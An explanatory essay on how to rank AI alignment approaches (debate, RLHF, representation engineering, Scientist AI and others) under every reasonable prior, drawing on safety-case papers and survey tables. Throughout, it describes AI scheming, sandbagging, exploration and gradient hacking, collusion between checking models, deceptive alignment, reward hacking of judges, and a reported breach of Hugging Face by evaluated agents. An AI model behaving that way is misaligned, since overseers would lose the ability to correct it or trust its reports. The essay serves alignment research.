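# When one AI alignment approach beats another under every reasonable prior

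## What it means to rank alignment approaches under every reasonable prior

AI alignment research develops technical methods, or alignment approaches, for keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, especially systems much more capable than present ones. Each approach depends on claims that could be false, and experts disagree about how likely those claims are to be true. The usual way to rank two approaches is to estimate each one's chance of working and compare the estimates, but this ranking persuades only people who accept the estimates. Some pairs of approaches, however, rank in the same order under every reasonable set of estimates.

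Suppose three alignment approaches, X, Y and Z, take the same resources to use, do the same good when they work and do the same harm when they fail. X works exactly when two claims, A and B, are both true. Y works exactly when A, B and a third claim, C, are all true. Z works exactly when an unrelated claim, D, is true.

Anyone comparing X with Y can stop early. Wherever Y works, X works too, so no one can rationally give Y the better chance, however optimistic they are about C. At best Y ties with X, for a person who is certain that C holds whenever A and B do. X against Z is harder. Someone who gives A and B together a 56% chance and D a 30% chance should prefer X. A colleague who agrees about A and B but gives D 70% should prefer Z, and nothing in the set-up shows which of them is right. (All the percentages for X, Y and Z are illustrations.)

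### The terms

A to D are assumptions, which are claims that must be true for an approach to work as intended. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) instead lists failure modes, which are conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. The absence of a failure mode can be treated as an assumption of the approach, but the two ideas don't match perfectly, because X is certain to fail if A is false, whereas an approach can meet one of Dung and Mai's failure modes and still work.

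A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. Four claims, each true or false, can combine in sixteen ways, called states, and a prior gives each state a credence, with all sixteen adding up to 100%. Four credences, one for each claim, would not be enough, because they don't determine how likely the claims are to be true together. A person who gives A and B 75% each might put the chance of both at about 56% if the claims are independent, or at anything from 50% to 75% if they are related.

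The expected value of an approach is its value in each state multiplied by the probability of that state, summed over all the states. When success is worth 1 and failure 0, this is just the chance of working. Real approaches differ in what success would achieve, so their expected values also depend on how much success is worth. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) gives the extreme case of a "do nothing" proposal, which has no chance of directly causing a catastrophe but also doesn't improve on what would have happened anyway.

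X dominates Y state by state, meaning that it does at least as well in all sixteen states and better in the two where A and B are true and C is false. In *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, Troffaes (2018) discards dominated options before introducing any probabilities, since no beliefs about the states could make a dominated option better than the one that dominates it.

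A second kind of dominance does depend on beliefs. One option dominates another across a set of priors when it has the higher expected value under every prior in the set. Troffaes illustrates the difference with two bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. The first pays 2.35 however the coin lands. The second pays 3 on tails and 0.5 on heads. Neither dominates state by state, because the first pays more on heads and the second pays more on tails. But the second bet's expected value is at most 2.30 within that range, so the first has the higher expected value under every allowed probability. If the chance of heads could be as low as 25%, the first bet would no longer dominate, because the second would then be worth about 2.38. Whether one option dominates another in this sense therefore depends on which priors count as reasonable.

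For other bets on the same coin, the ranking changes within the range. A bet that pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads is best when the probability of heads is below 40%. Between 40% and two thirds, a bet that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails is best. Above two thirds, a bet that pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails is best. Two options are incomparable when each beats the other under some prior in the set.

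The rule of preferring one option to another only when every prior agrees is old in economics. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, first circulated in 1986, derived it by dropping the standard requirement that a rational person can rank any two options. The result is a partial order, a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. In the example, X ranks above Y, and Z is not ranked against either. This differs from a tie, in which a slight improvement to Z would put it ahead of X. Here, X and a slightly improved Z would remain unranked, because someone who thought D very unlikely would still choose X.

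### The approaches to compare

Dung and Mai compare seven real approaches, which are less tidy than X, Y and Z. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and the first model is trained to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces some or all of the human judgments with those of an AI system applying written principles. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will outperform the supervisor.

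Debate has two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, on the assumption that truth is easier to defend than falsehood. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier parts for AI helpers. A new model learns to reproduce their combined results and becomes the helper in the next round. In representation engineering, researchers look for patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them to change the model's behavior. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions, stating its uncertainty, but pursue no goals of its own. Developers could also use it to check the actions of AI systems that do pursue goals.

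Three broader programmes also come up. Interpretability, which includes representation engineering, means reading a model's internal workings to learn what it represents or intends. Scalable oversight methods help people judge AI work that they cannot judge unaided, often by using AI; they include debate and iterated amplification. AI control limits and monitors AI systems so that they cannot do serious harm even if they are misaligned, meaning that their goals conflict with what their developers intend. Dung and Mai leave control out because they consider only methods that make a system safe through its training or design.

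The boundaries between alignment approaches are loose. For example, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) places scalable oversight in its chapter on control. A name like "debate" or "control" also covers many designs with different assumptions, so anyone ranking approaches has to specify which versions they mean. Hubinger presented each of his 11 proposals as one particular version of an approach, which the approach's inventors might not endorse.

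Hubinger's overview is an early side-by-side comparison of alignment approaches. It assesses each proposal on four components: whether the training objective is a good one, whether the trained model actually pursues it, whether developers could afford the training, and whether the finished system would be useful enough to compete. It doesn't rank the proposals, and it presents them in an order chosen only for teaching. Other work does rank approaches. For example, Worley's *Comparing AI Alignment Approaches to Minimize False Positive Risk* ranks three by their risk of failing after people have trusted them.

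### Why look for rankings that hold under every prior

Most fields would settle such questions by looking at track records. RLHF is standard for current models and has a track record with them, but the disputed cases concern systems whose work people can no longer check, and there is very little experience with those. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, says it is unclear whether existing work on misalignment will be enough as systems become more capable.

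In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached Hugging Face's systems. The breach is good evidence that the risk of losing control of AI is real, but weak evidence about whether, say, debate would do better than interpretability against a more capable system. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, established by the UN General Assembly, examined the breach in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. It left open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them. It also concluded that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, which makes the breach a poor test of any particular alignment approach.

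Without a track record, people rely on their credences, which differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control of AI systems "varies greatly", and traces the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. Alignment approaches rest on assumptions about the same things. If ranking X over Z depends on a 30% credence in D, a critic who puts D at 70% has no reason to accept the ranking.

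Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) make this idea precise in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*. They call a choice objectively rational if the person making it can convince others that it is right. Given their axioms, that holds when the chosen option has at least as high an expected value as the alternative under every prior in a set. They concede that "intersubjective" would be more exact than "objective", since the result depends on the shared set of priors. Someone who thinks the set leaves out a reasonable view can still object, but the argument is then about whether that view is reasonable, which is a narrower question than the exact probability of D.

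Requiring one approach to beat another under every reasonable prior leaves many pairs of approaches unranked. As Gilboa and colleagues note, the preferences that people can solidly justify are often incomplete, yet people still have to make decisions. Waiting for better evidence is also a decision, and it could leave society exposed in the meantime.

### Three questions that a ranking might answer

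People who ask which approach is best may be asking which to rely on when deploying a system, which to fund next, or which to drop. The same partial order is relevant to all three questions, but the answers can differ.

Someone deciding whether to deploy a system needs to know how safe it is, but a ranking gives only relative positions. X could beat Y under every prior and still have only a 5% chance of working, against 4% for Y, in which case neither should be trusted. Deployment calls for something more like a safety case, which Casper and colleagues describe as a structured argument that a system poses an acceptably low level of risk. The deployment decision also concerns approaches as they exist now, so what Scientist AI might become after years of research doesn't help a company releasing a model next month.

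Suppose X is already in place and a funder has money for one more approach. Y adds no protection, because it works only where X already does. Z adds protection in every state where D is true and X fails. If X has a 56% chance of working, Z has a 30% chance, and D is independent of A and B, funding Z raises the chance that at least one approach works from 56% to about 69%, while funding Y leaves it at 56%. This assumes that one working approach is enough and that the two don't interfere with each other. The funder should therefore choose Z even if they give Y a 50% chance of working. Dung and Mai similarly conclude that research on real techniques should often favour those that fail under different conditions from the leading ones, even over techniques that fail less often.

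However, research can change the assumptions. A good project on Y might find a way to do without C, which would make Y as good as X. The funder therefore has to consider both how the approaches compare today and what the next piece of work would change.

Dominance looks most useful for deciding which approaches to drop, but that is also where it is easiest to misuse. Y seems an obvious candidate only because the example made everything else equal. There could be a reason to keep Y if it had a lower safety tax, which is the researchers' term for the expense, lost performance and other burdens of using an approach. An approach protects no one if developers refuse to use it because of those burdens. Dung and Mai also recommend keeping some methods in reserve in case conditions change, for example if AI systems begin to resist being shut down. Incomparability is no reason to drop an approach,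 so there may be a stronger case for keeping Z than Y, even if most people think Z is unlikely to work.

### The steps of the procedure

1. List what each approach assumes, what it would achieve if it worked and what would follow if it failed.
2. Check whether one approach's assumptions are all among another's.
3. Check the conditions that such a comparison takes for granted, such as equal costs and equally bad failures.
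4. Choose the set of priors that count as reasonable, and say why.
5. Compute which approaches are ahead under every prior in the set, and record the partial order.
6. For each pair left unranked, find the break-even credence, the point at which the two expected values are equal and the ranking flips.
7. Repeat the comparison for combinations of approaches, if people will use several together.
8. Where nothing dominates, choose by a stated rule and report which credences the choice depends on.

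## Listing what each approach assumes and what it would achieve

The comparison begins with a table that has one row for each alignment approach and one column for each assumption. A tick means that the approach needs the assumption. Further columns at the end record what the approach would achieve if it worked, what would follow if it failed and what it costs to use. Leaving those aside, the table for X, Y and Z is short:

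| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Y | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Z | | | | ✓ |

Every later step uses this table, so omitting one of X's assumptions could wrongly rank X above Y. Such omissions are easy to make with real approaches, because researchers often publish lists of assumptions to explain one approach rather than compare several.

### Rules for the rows and columns

The assumptions listed in each row must together be sufficient for the approach to work. If X also needs an unlisted claim, E, and Y doesn't, then Y works in some states where X fails, and X no longer dominates. Each row should also leave out unnecessary assumptions. If Y would work without C, listing C makes Y look more fragile than it is.

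Safety cases offer a way to check whether a list of assumptions is sufficient. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) breaks each claim about safety into smaller claims. Unless the smaller claims logically imply the larger one, it adds a "side-claim" that they are enough. For example, it names three ways its ideal judging process could give false answers, then adds the claim that there are no others. A developer would support that claim by showing that people had searched hard for flaws. A table can include similar columns for "nothing else goes wrong", but each approach needs its own, because nothing else going wrong with debate is a different claim from nothing else going wrong with interpretability.

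Each assumption must mean the same thing in every row of the table. "The model does not scheme" can mean at least two things, because researchers define scheming differently. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) defines it as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals at any stage, including after release, and notes that earlier authors meant something a model does during training. A model could scheme in the newer sense but not in the earlier one, so a table that used one column for both would be wrong about at least one approach. Column headings should therefore state the full claim, including which system and which stage it concerns.

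All the lists must be equally detailed. Suppose A turns out to consist of three claims, A1, A2 and A3, all of which must be true. Splitting A in every list raises X's count from two to four and Y's from three to five, but Y's list still includes all of X's assumptions. Splitting D into three instead takes Z from fewer assumptions than X to more, although nothing about Z has changed. The subset relation doesn't depend on how finely the claims are divided, as counts do, provided each claim is divided the same way in every list. If A is split only in Y's list, the shared assumption appears under different names, and X's assumptions no longer look like a subset of Y's.

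Finally, the table must mark any assumption that implies another. Balesni and colleagues discuss "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test of its abilities. A developer might argue that a model cannot sandbag, that monitoring would reveal it, or that training has prevented it. "The model cannot sandbag" implies "the model is not sandbagging", but not the other way round. If one approach needs only the weaker claim and another needs the stronger one, their lists of assumptions look unrelated unless the table marks the implication. Marking it also rules out impossible states, since no prior can give any credence to a model sandbagging when it is unable to.

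### What a list of assumptions contains: debate

Some publications list the assumptions an approach needs. Others list failure modes, as Dung and Mai do, or problems the approach would help solve. A list of assumptions fits the table most directly, and the debate safety case contains a detailed one.

Buhl and colleagues, all affiliated with the UK AI Security Institute, consider an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman agent for AI research. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. Developers then reset the datacentre. The main danger is sabotage, for instance through faked results. To prevent it, the developers train the agent by a form of debate in which one player breaks an answer into subclaims and the other gives each subclaim a probability. The argument for safety has four parts:

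1. Training has brought the two players close to an equilibrium, in which neither could earn much more reward by playing differently.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a set limit.
4. At that error rate, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

These claims rest on assumptions that matter in different ways:

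| Assumption | If it is false |
|---|---|
| The models don't avoid rewarding strategies in order to keep training from reinforcing them ("exploration hacking") | Training may settle on dishonest play |
| A player can't win with a false argument whose flaw is too hard for either player to find (an "obfuscated argument") | Training may reward false answers |
| Human judgments, or a model's imitation of them, reliably reward correct answers | The system learns the judges' systematic errors |
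| A few bad actions can't do serious damage | Parts 3 and 4 of the argument fail |
| Small changes in the players' probabilities don't change the result ("stability") | The system returns no answer to the affected questions |

Unlike the other assumptions, stability isn't needed for the system to be safe. A debate that returns no answer hasn't produced a false one, although a system whose debates often ended this way would be of little use. The table should therefore record which assumptions the approach needs for safety and which it needs only for usefulness.

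The full argument makes many assumptions that these five lines leave out, including that realistic training can find the equilibrium in a reasonable time, that a model imitating the judges doesn't collude with the agent, and that successive runs of the agent can't coordinate despite the resets. Someone who compared the five-line version with an exhaustive list for another approach would be comparing how detailed the lists are rather than how much each approach assumes.

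Gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates its own training, also appears in two places, because it might stop training from reaching the right equilibrium at all or steer it to a different one. The assumption that the model can't do this should still have only one column. With two, someone who was, say, 90% confident in the assumption might treat the entries as independent and multiply them to get 81%. Buhl and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable because their agent is only slightly superhuman. For a far more capable agent, the column would need a new heading and probably a lower credence.

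The stakes matter even more when deciding which versions of an approach need separate rows. In a high-stakes setting, part 4 is false by definition, and part 3 loses its support because retraining after a mistake could come too late. "Debate for low-stakes research" and "debate for high-stakes decisions" should therefore be separate rows. Even for the low-stakes version, Buhl and colleagues thought in 2025 that nobody could yet make a strong argument. One major gap was that nobody knew how to rule out exploration hacking.

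### Assumptions about success and assumptions about evidence

The scheming paper is an earlier attempt to set out assumptions side by side, although it compares arguments for safety and not techniques. Balesni and colleagues wrote the chance that scheming leads to an unacceptable outcome as a product:

P(the AI can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it will scheme)

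Each argument is meant to show that one factor is small. For the first factor, "Scheming Inability" is the argument that the system lacks the reasoning ability to scheme. For the last factor, "Harm Inability" is the argument that the system couldn't cause catastrophic harm even if nobody tried to stop it, and "Harm Control" is the argument that the developer's control measures would prevent such harm. For the middle factor, the paper offers two supporting arguments, that tests would reveal scheming before deployment and that training is unlikely to produce it. According to the paper, a safety case could not yet rest mainly on either.

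The paper's summary table lists no assumptions common to Harm Inability and Harm Control, but in the main text Harm Control shares three assumptions with arguments from inability: that the developers have thought of every unacceptable outcome, that their tests resemble realistic routes to those outcomes, and that the tests bring out the system's full abilities. Harm Control also adds four more: that the testers are better than the AI at defeating the control measures, that the teams running the tests have the right incentives, that the measures stay effective over time, and that nobody steals or tampers with the system.

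In the longer version, Harm Inability seems to need a strict subset of the assumptions Harm Control needs. This is because the paper records the system's failure on tests of dangerous abilities as evidence, not as an assumption. But Harm Inability relies on those results to show that the system can't cause catastrophic harm even without restraints. That claim could be false, and Harm Control doesn't need it. If the table includes a column for that claim, neither approach's assumptions are a subset of the other's.

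Progress has also undermined this claim the most. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues wrote that the best publicly known agents could handle tasks that take a person up to 30 minutes, and they expected inability arguments to become harder to make as systems improved. Such an argument would be difficult to make for the agents that breached Hugging Face in 2026.

Some assumptions in a safety case concern the quality of the evidence, because the case has to convince someone. Anyone copying assumptions from a safety case needs to separate these from those the approach needs to work. If someone steals the model and runs it elsewhere, control measures no longer protect anyone, so theft belongs in the row for control. If the testers are worse than the AI at defeating the measures, a successful test proves little, but the measures may still work. The testers' skill therefore affects how much credence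 to give the claim that the measures work. Likewise, Buhl and colleagues ask for a guarantee against exploration hacking, but debate could succeed without a guarantee if the models happened not to do it.

Safety cases may also omit some hazards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment researchers for borrowing the idea from safety-critical industries without enough of the practice. Engineers in those industries use a safety case to reduce hazards throughout a system's life, while alignment researchers have tended to write theirs after development has finished, to justify deployment. Balesni and colleagues do say that scheming could cause harm before deployment and that their arguments apply throughout a system's life. Still, a safety case written to justify deployment may be a poor guide to what could go wrong earlier.

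### Problem lists, where longer is better

A list of failure modes converts fairly easily into a list of assumptions. Problem lists are much easier to misread.

The largest recent collection is in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of about 70 research agendas by Arb Research. Most entries name the problems that the agenda might help with. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* page defines 13 such problems, based on a 2023 list by the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple. Five of them are enough to describe these five agendas:

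| Agenda | Human values are hard to specify | Goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations | AI can fool its supervisors | Humans can't negotiate with superintelligence as equals | AI may escape confinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation engineering | ✓ | | | | |
| Data attribution | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| Sparse coding | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Monitoring concepts | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ |
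| Guaranteed-Safe AI | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

Activation engineering, also called activation steering, changes a model's internal activity to alter its behavior. Data attribution traces behavior back to particular training examples. Sparse coding, which includes work on sparse autoencoders, breaks internal activity into simpler features that people can interpret. Monitoring concepts means watching for activity that corresponds to ideas such as deception. Guaranteed-Safe AI aims for outputs with a quantitative guarantee that they meet a formal safety specification.

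The list for Guaranteed-Safe AI includes everything on the list for sparse coding, which includes everything on the list for data attribution, which includes everything on the list for activation engineering. The list for monitoring concepts also falls between those for data attribution and Guaranteed-Safe AI, but neither it nor the list for sparse coding contains the other. The lists seem to form a partial order with Guaranteed-Safe AI at the top.

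Each extra problem an agenda would address is another benefit if it succeeds, but each extra assumption is another thing that has to be true. An ambitious agenda may well have many of both, so the listing does not rank the agendas. Guaranteed-Safe AI has the longest problem list of the five, but according to its entry, it would also require researchers to "solve ontology", which roughly means matching an AI system's concepts to human ones.

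Neither a list of an approach's assumptions nor a list of the problems it would affect shows how likely it is to succeed. For example, an approach with ten independent assumptions, each 99% likely to be true, would have about a 90% chance of working, while an approach with a single assumption that is 30% likely to be true would have a 30% chance. The problem list is even less informative about this, because it records only what an approach would affect if it succeeded.

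The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety also contains a few lists of assumptions. Its *Inference-time* entry on steering, which covers methods closely related to activation engineering, explains how steering could help by listing about ten assumptions, for example that models can't deceive people without practice and that they learn roughly human concepts. The list for activation engineering itself contains one problem. The steering assumptions also don't distinguish steering from related approaches, because Arb Research gives the same list for "iterative alignment", the much wider family of methods that improve a model by adjusting its outputs.

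An approach's assumptions can't be read directly from the list of problems it doesn't address. If each approach had to assume that every such problem was absent, activation engineering would have 12 assumptions and Guaranteed-Safe AI only eight. But an approach can affect a problem without solving it, and a problem it doesn't address may be irrelevant to it or left to another approach. For example, one of the 13 problems is that someone else might deploy unsafe superintelligence first. Activation engineering doesn't address this, but whether it works on a given model doesn't depend on what others deploy.

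Arb Research acknowledges that the entries are rough. Its reviewers spent only about two hours on each one, were specialists in almost none of the areas, and describe the choice of problems as their "best guess", though they did ask 50 technical researchers for a quick review in their own fields. Even so, changing one entry could break the nesting. If the reviewers had decided that Guaranteed-Safe AI does not help when an AI fools its supervisors, sparse coding would no longer fit inside it.

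The nesting is also less surprising than it looks, because the first three columns of the table are the three most common problems in the survey (in 24, 29 and 26 agendas), and lists that draw heavily on a few common entries will often nest by chance. The entry for lie and deception detectors lists no problems. An empty list is a subset of every other list, so a mechanical comparison would put lie detectors at the bottom, even though the reviewers may have just left the field blank. A table needs separate marks for "no" and "not assessed".

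### The outcome column

Assumptions determine when an approach works, but not how much that matters. The outcome column has four entries for each approach, all on one scale, where zero is what would have happened without it:

- **Value if it works:** the good it would do if all its assumptions were true.
- **Value if it partly works:** what would remain if some of the assumptions were false. The entry should say which ones.
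- **Harm if it fails:** how much worse things would be than if nobody had used the approach.
- **Safety tax:** the cost of using it, whether or not it works.

If the debate system works, it produces mostly correct research on questions that people couldn't have answered or checked themselves. If only stability fails, developers still get answers to some questions. If obfuscated arguments win, developers get false results that they have reason to trust, which could be worse than no results. The safety tax includes judging and retraining throughout deployment, and the inconvenience of an offline datacentre that developers keep resetting.

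A safety method that fails can damage existing protections, yet "harm if it fails" is the entry people most easily leave at zero, because a failed method may seem merely useless. *The Rogue Scalpel* reports experiments in which activation steering made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, even when the steering direction was random.

Given a person's credences, the four entries combine into an expected value:

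expected value = P(works) × value if it works + P(partly works) × value if it partly works − P(fails) × harm if it fails − safety tax

For example, an approach might be worth 100 if it works and 40 if it partly works, with a harm of 60 if it fails and a tax of 5. Someone who gives these outcomes probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30% gets an expected value of 35. Someone who gives them 30%, 20% and 50% gets 3. If both kept their probabilities but put the harm at 120, the first person's figure would fall to 17 and the second's to −27, so the outcome entries need as much care as the assumptions.

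A safety tax can be negative, and one agenda in the Shallow Review is to find methods that improve alignment and capabilities together. A high tax can also keep developers from adopting an approach, and the table should count that effect only once. The simplest way is to give "developers will use it" its own column among the assumptions and limit the tax entry to the burden on developers who do use it.

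## Testing whether one approach's assumptions are contained in another's

Once the table is filled in, the quickest way to compare approaches is to look for one whose assumptions all appear in another's row. X needs A and B, while Y needs A, B and C, so X passes this test against Y. Subset dominance is the claim that X is ahead for this reason alone, and it rests on a rule of probability with a very short proof.

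### Why an extra assumption never helps

Take all the states in which A and B are true. C is true in some of them and false in the rest, so:

P(A and B) = P(A, B and C) + P(A and B, but not C)

The left-hand side is X's chance of working. The first term on the right is Y's chance, and the second term can't be less than zero, so X's chance is at least as high as Y's. This holds whatever the credences are and whether or not the claims are independent.

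The second term is also the size of X's lead, which depends on the prior. Suppose, for illustration, that two people both give A and B together a 56% chance. One gives C a 99% chance if A and B hold, which puts X ahead by about half a percentage point. The other gives C only a 50% chance in that case, which puts X ahead by 28 points. Both must agree that X is at least as likely to work, but they could disagree about whether the lead justifies any drawbacks of X.

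Tversky and Kahneman (1983) call this the conjunction rule in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They note that it also holds in theories where people give a lower and an upper probability instead of a single figure. If someone gives X a 40% to 70% chance, their lower probability for Y can be at most 40% and their upper probability at most 70%.

People often break the rule. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations that year, and gave an average of 0.47%. Adding the invasion could only lower the probability, but it made the story more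 plausible by supplying a reason for the break. A detailed account of how an alignment approach would work may also seem more probable than a simpler one, even though each added step is another thing that has to be true.

Putting the two lists of assumptions side by side can help. In another experiment, 63% of 59 people chose to bet on a six-roll sequence of colours from a die rather than a five-roll sequence, even though the longer sequence began with the shorter one. Tversky and Kahneman gave a different group two arguments about a similar pair of sequences and asked which was correct. In that group, 76% chose the argument that the shorter sequence must appear whenever the longer one does. The same kind of argument was much less effective in a problem about a woman's job and politics, and comparing alignment approaches is probably more like that problem than like betting on dice.

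### The general test

The conjunction rule is enough when approaches either work or fail and are otherwise equal. When they differ in what they achieve, we have to compare their values in each state. In general, X has at least as high an expected value as Y under every possible prior if and only if X does at least as well as Y in every possible state.

To prove the "if" part, write the difference between the expected values as a sum over the states:

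EV(X) − EV(Y) = sum of [credence in the state × (value of X there − value of Y there)]

If X does at least as well as the other approach in every state, none of the bracketed differences is negative. Credences are never negative either, so the sum can't be negative.

For the "only if" part, suppose Y does better than X in some state. Under a prior that puts 100% on that state, each approach's expected value is its value in that state, so Y is ahead. X therefore can't be ahead of Y under every prior unless it does at least as well in every state.

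Troffaes shows that, for someone completely ignorant about the states, an option's lowest possible expected value is its lowest value in any state. Applying this to the difference between X and Y also gives the test above. Both versions assume that choosing an approach doesn't change how likely the states are.

Hardly anyone is certain of one state, but a much less extreme prior is usually enough. Suppose Y beats X by 1 in some state, and X beats Y by at most 1 in all the others. Any prior that gives that state more than 50% puts Y ahead. If Y's advantage there is 3 instead, anything over 25% is enough. In general, if Y's advantage in that state is L and X's greatest advantage elsewhere is G, any prior that gives the state more than G / (G + L) puts Y ahead.

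Z works and X fails in any state where D is true and A is false, so the result implies that some prior favours Z. No calculation can rule out that prior, so anyone who wants to rank X and Z has to argue that the priors favouring one of them are unreasonable.

If every prior is allowed, the test shows only that X is at least as good as Y, because the two tie under some priors. X is strictly better under every prior that assigns nonzero probability to A and B being true and C being false.

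If two approaches work exactly when their assumptions are true and are otherwise equal, the general test is a comparison of their lists of assumptions. Suppose X needs an assumption, E, that isn't on Y's list. In a state where E is false and all of Y's assumptions are true, Y works and X doesn't. Such a state is impossible only if Y's assumptions imply E, as when Y assumes that a model can't sandbag and E is the assumption that it isn't sandbagging.

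### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai provide the best published table for trying the test on real approaches. Their paper first appeared as a preprint in October 2025, and the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI included it in July 2026. It sets the seven techniques described earlier against seven failure modes:

- **Safety tax:** developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of the technique.
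- **Capability gains:** AI systems become extremely capable, or their abilities jump suddenly.
- **Early deception:** strong tendencies towards deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals in order to avoid correction, emerge early in training.
- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate to undermine methods that use some of them to check others.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
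- **Hard evaluation:** judging work on a task is not much easier than doing it.
- **Bad generalization:** what a model learns from alignment training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

In the table below, a tick means the technique does not suffer from the failure mode, a cross means it does, and a question mark means the answer is unclear. Ticks had nearly the opposite meaning in the table for X, Y and Z, where they marked things an approach needed.

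| | Safety tax | Capability gains | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Bad generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (RLHF) | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| AI feedback (RLAIF) | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Debate | ? | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Representation engineering | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
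| Scientist AI | ✗ | ? | ✓ | ? | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Iterated amplification | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |

For this test, each cross counts as an assumption that the failure mode is absent. One technique ranks ahead of another if its crosses are a strict subset of the other's. The ordering could mislead even if every cell were right, because the test treats every failure mode as fatal and all seven techniques as equally valuable when they work. Dung and Mai don't derive an ordering, because their main concern is whether layers of protection would fail together.

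Of the 21 pairs that the seven techniques make, five have a strict order, and together they form a short chain. Representation engineering is at the top, with crosses only for early deception and bad generalization. Human feedback comes next, with those two crosses and three more. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization have all five of human feedback's crosses and one for collusion. Dung and Mai don't give human feedback that cross because its training signal comes from people. These last two techniques have identical rows, so they tie, and no other pair does.

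Ten pairs are incomparable. Eight of them match Scientist AI or iterated amplification with human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong generalization or representation engineering. The first two approaches have a cross for safety tax but not for early deception, and the reverse is true of the other four. To rank any of these eight pairs, a person has to weigh the chance that developers refuse to accept the safety tax against the chance that models learn to deceive early in training. The other two incomparable pairs match debate with human feedback and with representation engineering. Debate withstands early deception but not collusion, and the reverse is true of the other two approaches.

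The remaining five pairs depend on cells marked unclear. Four involve debate and depend on its safety tax. The fifth is Scientist AI against iterated amplification. Scientist AI is ahead if neither capability gains nor collusion would defeat it, and the pair is incomparable if either would. The table strictly orders at most eight of the 21 pairs, no matter how the three unclear cells are resolved.

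### How much depends on debate's safety tax

If debate has no serious safety tax, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization each have every cross that debate has, and debate also withstands early deception. Debate is then ahead of both, and incomparable with Scientist AI and iterated amplification. If debate does have a serious tax, it is no longer ahead of AI feedback or weak-to-strong generalization, and Scientist AI and iterated amplification are both ahead of it. Scientist AI has question marks in two columns, but they don't affect the comparison because debate has crosses in both.

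Dung and Mai left the cell open because debate looked resource-intensive, since it needs a human judge and long exchanges between several AI agents. They thought that AI judges, or a small amount of debate training, might reduce the resources needed. They also knew of no highly capable general model trained by debate.

Later experiments provide evidence about both drawbacks. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model from Google's Gemini family to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker AI model as the judge. Accuracy peaked at about 74.7% with debate, compared with 72.6% with ordinary AI feedback. As training continued, the debate-trained model stayed accurate, whereas the other model learned to fool its judge and became less accurate. But debate took more training steps to reach its peak, partly because only half of each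 batch trained the model to solve problems and the other half trained it to criticize solutions. Debate also made the software more complicated and the training harder to manage.

The long exchanges in debate may be unnecessary. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on coding and logic puzzles with five pairings of a stronger model and a weaker judge. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three pairings and had no effect in the other two. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit with fewer turns. The experiment tested only judging, so rebuttals might still be useful in training. But Kenton and colleagues found that an extra round helped when they deliberately weakened the judge.

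It is less clear that AI judges can replace people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports mixed results for AI judges. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, although the fall could be due to chance.

Together, these results suggest that debate has a moderate alignment tax on tasks with checkable answers. They provide little evidence about the tax on the tasks debate is meant for, where nobody can check the answer independently.

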